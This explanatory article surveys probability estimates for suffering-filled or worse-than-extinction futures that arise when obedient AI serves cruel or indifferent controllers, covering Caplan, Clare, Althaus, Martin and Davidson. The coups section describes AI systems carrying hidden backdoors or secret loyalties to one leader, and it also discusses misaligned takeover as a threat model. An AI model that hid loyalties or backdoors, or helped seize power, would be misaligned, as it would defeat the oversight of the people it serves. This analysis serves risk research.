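# Estimates of worse-than-extinction outcomes from AI under human control

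## What these estimates measure

Estimates of worse-than-extinction outcomes from AI under human control are attempts to estimate the probability of one kind of bad future. In it, people keep control of very capable AI systems, the systems do what those people ask, and the result is a lasting world that is worse than one in which humanity had died out. Much of the small literature on extreme suffering, to which this subject belongs, comes from two research groups, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering. Some of the numbers come from forecasting platforms, where members of the public assign probabilities to future events. All the figures are judgements, not observed frequencies, so each expresses how strongly someone believes a claim. The main difficulty is working out exactly what that claim is.

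### Obedient AI and the people it obeys

Discussion of catastrophic risk from AI usually concerns systems that escape human control. Alignment is the technical effort to prevent this, and in its narrow sense it means making AI obedient. An intent-aligned AI tries to do whatever its controller wants, though it can still misread an instruction or lack a fact. The controller is the person, group or state whose wishes the AI carries out.

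That definition does not restrict the wishes. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the belief systems behind history's worst atrocities, says that "an AI aligned with Stalin probably won't usher in utopia" and suggests that the worst futures may come from fanatics misusing intent-aligned AI rather than from AI that disobeys. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, considers solving intent alignment neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing vast suffering. It is insufficient partly because it could give cruel people a powerful and reliable tool. It may be unnecessary because developers might remove the most dangerous traits, such as a tendency towards destructive conflict with other AIs, without solving the whole problem. DiGiovanni also sees benefits in alignment work, since an uncontrolled AI might itself cause a great deal of suffering, but is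 unsure whether the work helps on balance.

In a human takeover, a person or small group gains control of a country or the world using AI that obeys them. In a misaligned takeover, AI systems gain control of the world in pursuit of goals their makers did not intend. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* adds the condition that, in a misaligned takeover, no other group of humans controls the AIs either. Under this condition, if an engineer secretly trains a company's AI to be loyal to the engineer, and the AI then betrays the company, the event is a human takeover, even though it looks to the company like a misaligned one.

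A near miss is an alignment attempt that almost succeeds, producing an AI whose goals involve a badly mistaken idea of human welfare. Such an AI may cause more suffering than one whose goals don't involve minds at all. Near misses are still alignment failures, so they belong with the misaligned cases.

### Cruelty and indifference

Suppose a head of state arranges for the army's new AI systems to answer to the head of state personally, rather than to the law. *Extreme power concentration*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists this among the routes to an automated coup. Unlike past coups, this one needs almost nobody's cooperation. Strikes and uprisings then achieve nothing, because machines do the work and the fighting. Suppose also that the ruler is a sadist who keeps enemies alive in order to hurt them and, if technology allows, creates new victims. No AI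 malfunctions at any point, and when the ruler dies, the systems that run the government may go on enforcing the ruler's values.

Suppose instead a rich and peaceful society that holds elections. Its economy runs on digital minds, computer programs complex enough to have experiences, though philosophers disagree about whether any program could. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, points out that animals evolved to learn from pain, which suggests that artificial learners might also learn more efficiently if some of their signals are negative. In this society, companies run enormous numbers of suffering workers because they are the cheapest, and voters, who bear these workers no ill will, seldom think about them. DiGiovanni draws a parallel with slavery, which slaveholders kept up mostly for the labour and which continued because people lacked moral concern for the victims. The example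 depends on how hard it is to build workers that do not suffer, which nobody knows yet. This future is unlikely by default if such workers are easy to build, but the society may not bother if they are costly.

Both examples are s-risks (suffering risks), meaning risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale, for example more than has existed on Earth so far. The dictator example is an agential s-risk, in which an agent causes the suffering on purpose. The rich society example is an incidental s-risk, in which the suffering is a side effect of pursuing another goal. Baumann notes that people responsible for the incidental kind may be wholly indifferent, or may prefer a painless alternative but refuse to pay for it. Natural s-risks, such as wild animals suffering on many planets, can occur without anyone in control.

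Two motives come up repeatedly on the agential side. Malevolence means a high degree of sadism, psychopathy, narcissism or Machiavellianism (a taste for manipulating others). Ideological fanaticism means unquestioning commitment to a belief system that condemns doubters and may hold that outsiders deserve to suffer. The two often occur together, but a fanatic may inflict cruelty out of sincere conviction without enjoying it.

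Baumann offers such scenarios as informed guesses and warns that together they might account for only a small fraction of s-risks, the rest being ones nobody has thought of. An estimate that adds up known scenarios therefore leaves out an unknown share of the risk.

### Vast suffering and futures worse than extinction

The most cited definition of an s-risk, from Sotala and Gloor's *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), is severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all that has existed on Earth so far. People kill roughly 70 billion land animals a year for meat, by DiGiovanni's count, but Baumann still excludes factory farming because an s-risk would have to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude.

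The Center on Long-Term Risk later adopted a different definition, which requires the suffering to be significant relative to expected future suffering. The essay *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* describes the change and favors the new wording. Under this definition, two forecasters who expect different amounts of future suffering may be estimating the likelihood of different events.

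A worse-than-extinction outcome is a lasting future that, on the stated moral view, is worse than one in which humanity has died out. The concept overlaps with that of an s-risk, a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, but the two differ. A universe filled one quarter with suffering and three quarters with happiness would be an s-risk come true, yet someone who thinks happiness can outweigh suffering may prefer it to an empty universe. Conversely, a small population living in misery forever might be worse than extinction without reaching an astronomical scale.

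Sotala and Gloor make this precise with a deliberately crude sum. Count a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1 and never existing as 0. They then distinguish:

- an astronomical suffering outcome, in which some fraction of a huge population suffers so badly that the total overwhelms all the suffering in Earth's history;
- a net suffering outcome, in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones at some point in time;
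- a pan-generational net suffering outcome, in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones across everybody who will ever live.

Classical utilitarians, who add up happiness and subtract suffering, might accept either of the first two if it led to a much happier future. They would always reject the third, since on this sum it is worse than nobody existing. People who hold a form of suffering-focused ethics, moral views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness or other goods, may judge a future worse than extinction even if only a small share of its inhabitants are in agony. A forecaster who reports a probability for "worse than extinction" without naming a moral view has only partly defined the event. The crude sum also ignores how intense the suffering is, and it gives extinction a value of zero, whereas many people regard extinction as a terrible loss in itself and would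 give it a value below zero.

### Three outcomes that estimates often merge

Many published figures concern "existential catastrophe", a much wider category than worse-than-extinction outcomes. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* reports that Ord would include a future that locks in the present state of civilisation when humanity could have done far better, though almost nobody would choose extinction over such a future.

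The mildest outcomes are bad but recognisable societies. 80,000 Hours takes seriously the possibility that a handful of people make every important decision while everyone else lives more comfortably than the richest people do today. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes "ikigai risks", in which people are safe and well off but have lost their sense of purpose. Someone who cares about self-government may think these losses grave, but the lives in such societies are still mostly worth living.

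It is harder to say whether permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction. Entrenchment, or lock-in, means making a regime or set of values last indefinitely, and stable totalitarianism is a totalitarian regime that lasts for millennia or forever. North Korea gives some idea of the conditions. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes most of its 26 million people as living in misery, with nearly half of them malnourished. The comparison with extinction depends on whether people under such a regime would have lives worth living, and outsiders are poor judges of that. Sotala and Gloor cite research in which slum-dwellers reported more satisfaction with their lives than one might expect, though they caution that life satisfaction is different from the absence of suffering. A secure tyranny might also become less brutal. 80,000 Hours observes that a ruler who can never lose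 power has no rational need to torture dissidents, so the remaining worry is torture motivated by spite or fanaticism.

Only some permanent tyrannies are worse than extinction, and some futures worse than extinction involve no tyrant, as with the society that lives off its digital workers. A probability for one of these outcomes therefore cannot be used for another. Reducing the probability of one can also raise the probability of another, which is partly why *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson 2025) treats astronomical suffering and extinction together.

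### One per cent of what

An unconditional probability is a share of all the futures a forecaster considers possible. A conditional probability is a share of only the futures that meet some condition, such as "alignment works". Suppose a forecaster believes alignment works in 500 of 1,000 possible futures. An unconditional probability of 1% then covers ten of the 1,000 futures, while a 1% probability conditional on alignment working covers five. If the forecaster instead believes alignment works in only 100 of the 1,000, the conditional probability covers one.

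Confusing conditional and unconditional estimates can hide a large disagreement. One forecaster might give alignment a 10% chance of success and think a cruel ruler would hold permanent power in 10% of the futures where it succeeds. Another might give alignment a 90% chance and put the same danger at about 1.1%. Both arrive at an unconditional estimate of 1%, although they disagree ninefold about how dangerous human controllers are. A low unconditional estimate may also come from someone who has no faith in rulers but expects misaligned AI to take over first.

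Comparisons between human takeover and misaligned AI takeover should also separate likelihood from severity. Judging which is more likely requires an unconditional probability for each. The question of which would be worse is conditional on the takeover happening, so a person can answer it without estimating how likely either one is.

### The estimate as a product

With these pieces in place, an estimate for the dictator's case has four factors:

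expected suffering = (chance that someone gains control through obedient AI) × (chance that the control becomes permanent, given that they gain it) × (chance that the controller is cruel, given permanent control) × (amount of suffering that then follows)

The first factor already includes the chance that alignment works well enough for the AI to obey. The last factor is an amount, so the result is an average over possible futures, generally called expected disvalue. It is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by how bad that outcome would be, summed over outcomes. How to measure badness is as much a moral question as an empirical one.

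The risk from indifference is a second product, added to the first. The cruelty factor becomes the chance that the controller does not care who suffers, and the amount of suffering will probably differ too. The first factor also changes meaning, because indifferent control can come about without a human takeover. In the society with digital workers, nobody seized power and the controller is the whole electorate. An estimate that starts from the chance of a coup leaves out such cases.

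Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of control is 10%, of permanence 30% and of cruelty 20%. Multiplied together, they give 0.6%. If half of these cases are worse than extinction, the chance of an outcome that bad is 0.3%. Quoting the 20% by itself would overstate that risk more than sixtyfold. If each of the three chances could be too high or too low by a factor of three, and all the errors ran the same way, the 0.6% could be anything from about 0.02% to 16%.

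Each "given" in the formula matters because the factors depend on one another. 80,000 Hours thinks people willing to seize power are quite likely to have other bad traits. If so, the share of cruel people in the general population is the wrong number to use for the third factor, and is probably too low.

Almost every published figure covers only one or two of these factors. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates that 6–12% of the world's people could count as ideological fanatics. This bears on the third factor, but it describes the public rather than the people who end up in charge. The same essay cites a Metaculus forecast of a 74% chance that several powers will share the world after transformative AI, which bears on the first factor.

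*David Althaus's Shortform*, a series of brief online posts, gives a rare figure that spans several factors. Althaus was responding to Stephen Clare's estimate of about 1 in 30,000 that a totalitarian regime will control the world indefinitely. Althaus put the chance of a different event at "perhaps even more than 1%", about three hundred times higher. In that event, a totalitarian or fanatical regime holds a non-trivial part of the universe and causes astronomical suffering there indefinitely. Althaus's regime can share the universe with free societies, which makes it much easier to bring about than Clare's, although Clare's estimate doesn't require the suffering. Even this broader figure is the chance of an s-risk, which is not necessarily worse than extinction, because many moral views would still rank the universe as a whole above extinction if the rest of it flourished. Althaus also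 admits to not having thought much about the figure.

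## The chance that someone gains permanent control

The chance that someone gains control and the chance that the control becomes permanent have drawn more attention than the other two factors, the ruler's cruelty and the amount of suffering. Most people who have estimated these chances had totalitarianism in mind, a form of government that demands complete subservience from the whole population and enforces it with surveillance and violence. Their estimates range from 1 in 30,000 to 10%, but much of that spread comes from estimating different events. Some are for a government of the entire world and others for a regime that keeps control of one large country, and the periods they cover range from thirty years to a thousand.

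### Caplan's 5% over a thousand years

The economist Bryan Caplan (2008) estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He gave the estimate in *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks, and admitted that it involved guesswork.

*What the Future Holds*, a preview of the chapter on the blog Bet On It, starts from the observation that the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last long. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese go back to fairly normal lives. The world has little to fear from a permanent version if totalitarianism is short-lived by nature, but if these regimes were merely unlucky, a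 later one could learn from their mistakes.

Caplan thought that a totalitarian regime outlives its founder only if the next generation of leaders still believes in it. As long as free countries exist, the regime has to either expose its future leaders to outside influences, which weaken their belief, or fall behind its rivals. Caplan concluded that the main technological danger is anything that solves this problem of succession, and that the main political danger is movement towards a world government, which would leave no free country for comparison.

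Caplan also gave four conditional estimates:

- 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall during the thousand years;
- 25% if the number of countries falls to one;
- 3% if genetic screening for personality traits becomes cheap and accurate and people remain free to make their own reproductive choices;
- 10% if the same screening comes with extensive government regulation.

The two figures about countries differ by a factor of 250, while the two about screening differ by a factor of about three, so Caplan's 5% depends far more on whether the world unites than on screening. The screening figures probably differ because of who chooses. A government that regulates screening could favour obedient children, but parents who choose for themselves have little reason to, which may be why the estimate for that case is below 5%.

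The same figures imply about a 20% chance that the number of countries falls to one. A totalitarian world government would leave only one country, so nearly all of the 5% chance of a thousand-year tyranny must come from futures with a single country. If such a tyranny has a 25% chance in those futures, their probability must be about 20%, because 20% × 25% = 5%. Someone who accepts the rest of the argument but gives the world only a 2% chance of uniting should put the chance of a thousand-year tyranny at 0.5%.

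In a post on Econlib (2008), Caplan told readers who feared for their own future that they were taking his chapter too seriously. The time span of his 5% estimate helps explain his calm. Over a thousand years, 5% comes to about 0.5% per century if the danger is the same in every century. He also warned that exaggerated fear of other catastrophes could become the excuse for a world government, and so for tyranny.

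### Clare's two calculations

AI could weaken both of the obstacles that Caplan described, succession and free rivals. Stephen Clare's 2024 article for 80,000 Hours, *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, names three forces that have brought down totalitarian regimes: foreign enemies, resistance at home and the death of the leader. AI could weaken all three. A state with a large lead in AI could defeat its rivals or intimidate them into submission. Surveillance and autonomous weapons could stop a resistance movement before it becomes a threat. A dictator could order an AI system to keep pursuing the regime's aims after the dictator's death, make many copies of it, and use error-correcting software to keep its goals from drifting.

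Clare then multiplied three probabilities. 80,000 Hours updated the article in response to feedback, and the current version's calculation gives a very different result.

| Step | First version | Revised version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The technology exists | Someone invents an AI system that gives its controller a decisive edge over rivals: 10% | Future technologies, particularly AI, make entrenchment technically possible: 25% |
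| Someone turns it to this purpose | A totalitarian state invents it first, or the state that invents it first becomes totalitarian: 3% | A leader or group tries to use the technology to entrench their rule: 25% |
| The attempt succeeds | The state uses AI to entrench its rule for ever: 1% | They gain a decisive advantage over rivals and entrench their rule: 5% |
| Result | 0.003%, or about 1 in 30,000 | 0.3%, or about 1 in 330 |

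The result rose about a hundredfold. The probability that the technology exists rose by a factor of 2.5, the probability that someone uses it for this purpose by a factor of about eight, and the probability of success by a factor of five.

The questions in the rows differ slightly between the two versions, however. The "decisive edge" over rivals moved from the top row to the bottom one, and the middle row is no longer about which state gets there first. One reader of the first version had asked why a tyranny would need a decisive edge from the start, and whether it might begin as a democracy or even a company. The revised middle row fits that objection, since it now covers an attempt by any leader or group.

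The revised figure covers roughly the next century, so it is comparable to Caplan's 0.5% per century, not the full 5%. Over the same period, Clare's revised figure is lower than Caplan's by less than a factor of two, although an older profile from 80,000 Hours called the risk "much lower" than Caplan's estimate. The two numbers are similar even though Caplan based his on political unification and Clare relied on AI. This agreement is weak evidence, because the danger Caplan describes may not be spread evenly over the centuries.

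The estimated 25% chance that somebody would try to gain permanent control looks low. 80,000 Hours reports that about half of the world's countries are autocracies according to V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, and that several rulers have spent heavily on living longer. Kim Il-Sung, North Korea's founder, funded longevity research and received transfusions of young people's blood. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions in state funds on life extension. If a technology for permanent rule existed for several decades, a 75% chance that nobody would try to use it needs explaining. Raising the 25% estimate to 100% lifts the total to about 1.25%. But if hopeless attempts also count as trying, the estimated chance that an attempt succeeds should be lower.

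Clare puts the chance of success at only 5% because a would-be eternal dictator has to solve hard technical problems, overcome fierce resistance and survive changes that nobody can foresee. Clare also expects people to make a big effort to stop something so awful. The 5% already includes the effect of that effort, so the chance would be higher if people took the low number as a reason not to bother.

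The last step also leaves out the possibility that a government entrenches itself in one large country without ruling any other. This is one of four routes that 80,000 Hours describes, along with conquest by a state with overwhelming AI, international institutions that drift into tyranny, and the collapse of a democracy from within. Such a government does not need a decisive advantage over its rivals, but the calculation requires one. Clare suggests that control of a single great power may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. The 0.3% is probably best read as an estimate for regimes that come to dominate the world, or a large part of it, and the chance of permanent tyranny somewhere must be higher.

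### How far the answer moves when the inputs move

Halving each of Clare's revised inputs gives 12.5% × 12.5% × 2.5%, or about 0.04%. Doubling each gives 50% × 50% × 10%, or 2.5%. The second result is 64 times the first, although each input changes by only a factor of two in either direction.

A factor of two is a small error for questions like these. Doubling every input in the first version gives an upper end of 0.024%, which is still below 0.04%, the bottom of the revised range. A range around the original 1 in 30,000 that seemed generous would therefore have excluded the revised estimate.

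The answers to the three questions in the calculation all depend on a judgement about how powerful AI will become, so errors in them are not independent and are unlikely to cancel out. Someone who underrates AI will probably underrate the chance that entrenchment becomes possible, the temptation to try it and the chance that it works.

Uncertainty in the inputs also raises the average. Suppose each input is equally likely to be half or double the stated figure. If the errors are independent, the average of the product is about 0.6% rather than 0.3%. If all three inputs are wrong in the same direction together, the average is about 1.3%, because the 2.5% case raises it much more than the 0.04% case lowers it. Expected disvalue depends on the average, so the correction applies to Clare's total if the inputs were middle guesses, but not if they were already averages.

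### Ruling part of the future

In reply to Clare's first estimate, Althaus put the chance of a regime that causes astronomical suffering in part of the universe at "perhaps even more than 1%". Their estimates differed by a factor of about three hundred, but Clare has since revised the first figure, and they now differ by a factor of about three. Althaus supports the 1% figure mostly by explaining why it is easier to rule part of the future than all of it.

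Clare argued that a stable totalitarian superpower would be bad for every other country, which gives them all a strong reason to work against it. Althaus doubted this, because autocracies often help each other. Nazi Germany, fascist Italy and imperial Japan did so in the 1940s, and Althaus sees a loose alliance today among Russia, China, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. Autocracies produce roughly 20–25% of the world's output. Extrapolating naively, Althaus suggested that a coalition of them might control the same share of humanity's future if they do not reform.

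In Althaus's account, whether the arrangement would last also depends on the balance between attack and defence and on how much free countries care. If defending territory is easy, nobody can remove an entrenched regime without unacceptable losses. Free countries may want to end the suffering under a neighbouring regime, but they also value national sovereignty, staying out of others' affairs and their own citizens' lives. Althaus agreed with Clare that a single regime is very unlikely to control all or even most of the future.

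The shares of the world that different regimes held in the past mostly count against the extrapolation, because they were a poor guide even to the following century. According to 80,000 Hours, about a third of the world's people lived under communist governments in the mid-1980s. The same method would then have given communism a third of the future, but the Soviet Communist Party fell from power in 1991. The British Empire held about a quarter of the world's land and people at its peak. In V-Dem's data, every country was an autocracy before 1849, and over half are democracies today.

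Althaus can reply that AI changes the rule, because it might make the division of the world between regimes permanent. The important number is then the share that autocracies hold when entrenchment becomes possible, and today's share is a reasonable first guess. The argument also depends on the technology making entrenchment possible, for which Clare's figure is 25%. Suppose autocracies still held a fifth of the world at that point and kept it. Althaus's 1% would follow if there were a 4% chance that one of them was fanatical or totalitarian enough to cause suffering on an astronomical scale, since 25% × 4% = 1%. On this reading, "perhaps more than 1%" is not an extreme estimate, though the 4% is itself a guess.

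One remaining objection is that economic output may not translate into a share of the future, especially if AI lets one country grow much faster than the others. An autocratic bloc could end up with very little if it fell behind, or much more than a quarter if it pulled ahead. The other objection is that an autocracy need not be totalitarian. China accounts for most of the output in Althaus's 20–25%, while strictly totalitarian states such as North Korea produce a tiny part of it. The extrapolation therefore depends heavily on what kind of state China will be when shares of the future become fixed, and on whether any democracy has become a tyranny by then.

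Althaus and Clare partly have different cases in mind when they discuss whether other countries would intervene. A superpower that sets out to conquer the world gives its neighbours a reason to fight, and the alliance of Germany, Italy and Japan lost its war. A regime that stays within its borders gives them much less reason. The Kim family has ruled North Korea for more than 76 years, even though many stronger states are hostile to it. Clare's argument from resistance is a good reason to doubt that global conquest would succeed, but it gives little reason to expect that anyone would stop a tyranny in one country from becoming permanent.

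### Martin's scores

In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a review for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Samuel Martin instead wrote stories. Each describes a catastrophe in which AI systems broadly do what people ask. All are set ten to twenty years ahead, in a world where companies and armies use AI everywhere, regulation lags behind, and the great powers distrust each other. Martin scored each story from 1 to 10 for likelihood, assuming this background, and for severity, defined as how likely the events are to end in an existential catastrophe. A severity of 10 means that they certainly would.

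Martin lists five of the stories under totalitarianism. A sixth, "Hell on Earth", is under social decay but comes closest to a worse-than-extinction outcome.

| Scenario | What happens | Likelihood | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2084 | China turns totalitarian, gains a huge lead in AI and conquers the world | 2 | 6 |
| Silent Strings | A coalition allied with China's ruling party spreads a totalitarian ideology through trade and propaganda | 3 | 5 |
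| Freedom in Security | A Western alliance's temporary surveillance against terrorism and rogue AI becomes permanent | 3 | 4 |
| Let Them Eat Cake | Automation leaves most people without work or political leverage, beneath a very rich elite | 6 | 4 |
| Authoritarian Pivotal Act | A company with obedient superintelligent AI takes over the world to stop others from building a dangerous one | 3 | 4 |
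| Hell on Earth | Persuasive AI spreads ideologies that glorify suffering until they dominate | 2 | 8 |

"2084" gets a 2 for likelihood because China would have to become totalitarian, decide on world conquest, and be confident of winning a nuclear war, which Martin thinks would take a military lead equivalent to a century or more of progress. "Silent Strings" scores a little higher because it needs no conquest, but it relies on AI persuasion far stronger than anything Martin found evidence for. "Hell on Earth" relies on similar persuasion and also needs the worst ideologies to be the ones that spread.

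Martin's overall argument against totalitarian scenarios is that totalitarian states have been rare. Most stories in which they take over the world assume that AI would give them an extreme advantage over free societies, and Martin saw no good evidence that it would.

The scores are not probabilities, so a 3 does not mean 30%. Martin describes them as initial intuitions for deciding which scenarios deserve more research. Martin gives a 7 for likelihood to one story outside the table, about unreliable AI products that nobody regulates properly, but warns that it may not be more than 50% likely. The scale also starts at 1, so even a one-in-a-million event would score at least 1.

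Multiplying likelihood by severity doesn't work either. It would make "Let Them Eat Cake" the most serious scenario in the table, at 24, ahead of "Hell on Earth" at 16. But Martin thinks the society in "Let Them Eat Cake", with its rich owners and idle poor, might see little repression because the elite has no ideological motive for it. The severity scale also stops at certain existential catastrophe, so it can't represent an outcome worse than extinction. Martin writes that "Hell on Earth" puts humanity on a path towards such outcomes, but gives it an 8 because the ideology might not last. A story in which terrorists' engineered viruses kill more than half of humanity also gets an 8.

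Martin observes that an ideology that spreads by persuasion has to appeal to people, so the more abhorrent its values, the less likely it is to spread peacefully. This is why "Silent Strings" gets a lower severity score than "2084". The chance of gaining control may therefore fall as the result gets worse where rulers need consent, but not necessarily where they rely on force. This possible link affects any estimate that multiplies such factors.

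### Coups with obedient AI

Martin's "Authoritarian Pivotal Act" starts inside an AI company, and Martin gave it a 3 partly because anyone planning it would struggle to recruit talented people and keep them quiet. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) challenges that assumption. It identifies three developments that would let a small group seize power: AI workers personally loyal to an institution's leader, AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people's exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities.

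In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, says that AI could remove the need for accomplices in seizing power. Hundreds of people now help develop a leading AI system, and some of them would notice if a colleague tried to make it serve one person. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, one person at the top could direct the work without involving anyone else. Davidson estimates that a leader who secretly diverted 1% of the company's computing power could set the equivalent of a million very able people to work on plans for seizing power. An AI secretly loyal to that leader could build the same loyalty into every later system, including those that run the armed forces.

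From there Davidson sees three routes to power. The plotters might subvert the existing army, for instance through a hidden backdoor in its AI systems. They might build their own armed forces and economic base. Or an elected leader might use AI while dismantling the checks on their power, as Hugo Chávez dismantled them in Venezuela without AI.

Past coups give some support to the idea that someone could seize power. Davidson counts more than 200 successful military coups in the second half of the twentieth century, though they rarely happened in mature democracies. Coups in weaker states are limited evidence about the United States today, where a plotter would need the cooperation of many people who would refuse. They become more relevant if AI makes that cooperation unnecessary. The argument depends mainly on whether AI will do that, which past coups can't show.

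In a July 2025 interview, Davidson estimated a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup within thirty years. This is the judgement of one specialist who works to prevent such coups. The interview appeared as the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* and as The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*.

Multiplying Clare's first two steps gives about a 6% chance, over a century, that the technology exists and somebody tries to entrench their rule with it. Davidson thinks a successful coup has a 10% chance in less than a third of that time. The events differ, since a plotter may want power without planning to hold it forever, and a ruler already in office can entrench their rule without a coup. Even so, anyone who accepts Davidson's figure will find it hard to keep Clare's 25% chance that someone tries.

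The two totals can still both be right if coups seldom lead to permanent rule, and much of the disagreement about permanent rule is over how often they would. If the chance of a coup is 10%, Clare's 0.3% holds only if no more than about one coup in thirty ends in the kind of entrenchment Clare meant. If one in ten did, the chance of permanent control would be about 1%, and if one in three did, about 3%.

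Once AI has dealt with domestic resistance and succession, a regime still has foreign rivals. Clare's calculation requires the regime to gain a decisive advantage over them, which is the hardest part. Davidson describes a scenario where it doesn't need one. In this scenario, the United States remains a democracy through its own dangerous period, and a few years later Xi Jinping uses powerful AI to cement control over China. The two countries then compete or strike deals, and China remains a dictatorship indefinitely. This is the same divided world that Althaus describes, but Davidson adds an explanation of how it could come about.

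Coups in different countries may also be connected. Davidson imagines a far more powerful United States selling India AI systems that are secretly loyal to American interests, or giving chosen politicians there exclusive access to superintelligent AI. One government could then control several countries without an open war of conquest and the resistance it provokes. The result would resemble the rule over much of the world that Clare's calculation describes.

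### How people would live under permanent rule

Althaus's figure is the only one of these probabilities that includes suffering. Caplan calls a totalitarian world order "very bad" but does not measure how bad. 80,000 Hours says life under stable totalitarianism could be as bad as extinction or worse, but its calculation does not include the probability that it would be. Davidson's probability counts any successful coup, even if the plotter governs mildly afterwards.

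Althaus thinks it unclear how much suffering lasting autocracies would create. Althaus supposes that most people in China, leaving aside political prisoners, the Uyghurs and other persecuted people, are doing fairly well today, while many people in Iran are not. Martin says the ideology in "Silent Strings" might aim at little more than stability and economic growth, or might remake human nature into something full of suffering. Martin thinks the most damaging takeovers would be led by people who already had malevolent tendencies, but does not expect these takeovers to be the most common.

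## The chance that the controller is cruel

Some permanent rulers would want others to suffer, either because they enjoy their pain or because they believe that certain people deserve it. Psychologists have measured both tendencies in the general public, but their results change severalfold with the wording of the question. They have very little data on the people who might control very capable AI, so any estimate of the chance that the controller is cruel has to rely on argument to extrapolate from the public to those people.

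### Malevolent traits in past dictators

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, study the four traits that make up malevolence: sadism, psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. Psychopaths are callous, bold and impulsive, and feel little guilt, while narcissists overrate their own importance and crave admiration. Many people show mild versions of these traits, such as by flattering their boss or enjoying a rival politician's embarrassment, but only very pronounced traits count as malevolence. Only sadism involves wanting suffering for its own sake. The other traits make a person readier to cause suffering for gain, or less likely to care about it.

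Althaus and Baumann's main evidence about rulers is biographical. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch. Mao took pleasure in watching torture. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and filmed. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, recalled that Hitler loved the film and had it shown repeatedly. Althaus and Baumann name seven more dictators who in their view clearly had such traits: Saddam Hussein, Mussolini, Kim Il-sung, Kim Jong-il, Duvalier, Ceaușescu and Pol Pot.

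Althaus and Baumann admit that judging the personality of people long dead is always uncertain. Hindsight adds a bias, because historians and journalists probably notice cruelty more readily in leaders who caused disasters than in leaders who did good. The list also gives no total number of dictators, so it can't show what share were malevolent. Ten malevolent dictators would be 20% of fifty but 2% of five hundred. Althaus and Baumann also name autocrats who seem to have been kinder, among them Lee Kuan Yew, Atatürk and Juan Carlos I of Spain, but they picked these by hand too.

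It is also unclear how much of the harm came from personality. Political collapse favours people who are willing to murder and betray, but it also makes atrocities more likely whoever is in charge. Power itself tends to corrupt. Althaus and Baumann accept that extremist ideologies have plausibly shaped history much more than leaders' personalities, but they point out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm. The comparison is useful because it holds the political system roughly constant, but it involves only three men, and the later two inherited a party that had good reasons not to want another Stalin.

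### How common the traits are

*What is malevolence?*, a follow-up essay on measuring these traits, collects figures for the general public.

| What researchers measured | Who took part | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychopathy, by any recognised test | 11,497 adults in Western countries | 4.5% |
| Psychopathy, by a strict checklist that gives weight to criminal behaviour | The part of the same pool that took this test | 1.2% |
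| Narcissistic personality disorder, with at least one symptom causing problems | 43,093 adults in the United States | 6.2% |
| The same disorder, with every counted symptom causing distress or impairment | The same adults | 1.0% |
| Agreement that they would like to make some people suffer, even at the cost of going to hell with them | Over 37,000 people in more than 30 countries | 16.7% |
| Disagreement that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable | The same people | 11.8% |

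The psychopathy figures come from Sanz-García and colleagues (2021), who pooled 16 samples and gave an uncertainty range of 1.6% to 7.9% for the 4.5% rate. Using the strict psychopathy checklist cuts the rate by a factor of almost four, and using a stricter rule for narcissism cuts that rate by a factor of six. Neither the looser nor the stricter measures are clearly right. The strict checklist is a poor guide to future rulers because it counts criminal convictions, which people who reach high office have mostly avoided. The strict rule for narcissism leaves out narcissists who are content with themselves, and they may be more likely to succeed.

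Adding the rows together would count many people more than once, because the traits correlate strongly. Some psychologists think a single "dark factor" underlies them all, much as general intelligence underlies scores on different mental tests. The overlap also makes it hard to tell which trait caused the harm in any historical case.

Psychopathy and narcissism are the traits with clinical prevalence rates, but they mostly bear on whether a ruler would be indifferent. The row about making people suffer comes closest to cruelty, but it is a single questionnaire item about "some people", so a parent thinking of the person who murdered their child could honestly agree. Perhaps 4% of respondents answered insincerely. Removing that many would still leave about 13% agreeing, and the essay argues that people have more reason to hide such wishes than to invent them.

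Questionnaires fail in the cases that matter most, because a clever person who wants a powerful job can work out which answers to give. No existing test of malevolence is manipulation-proof. Psychologists' samples from clinics and prisons also contain few malevolent people with good self-control, because such people rarely seek treatment or get caught.

### From the public to the rulers

Estimating the share of malevolent people among rulers takes one more number, which is how much likelier a malevolent person is than anyone else to gain power. If p is the malevolent share of the public and k is this ratio, then

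malevolent share of rulers = kp / (1 − p + kp)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that p is 1% and k is 10. Out of 10,000 people, 100 are malevolent and 9,900 are not. Give each ordinary person one lottery ticket for power and each malevolent person ten. The malevolent people then hold 1,000 of the 10,900 tickets, or about 9%. Other illustrative inputs give very different answers:

| Malevolent share of the public | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
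| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 9% | 50% |
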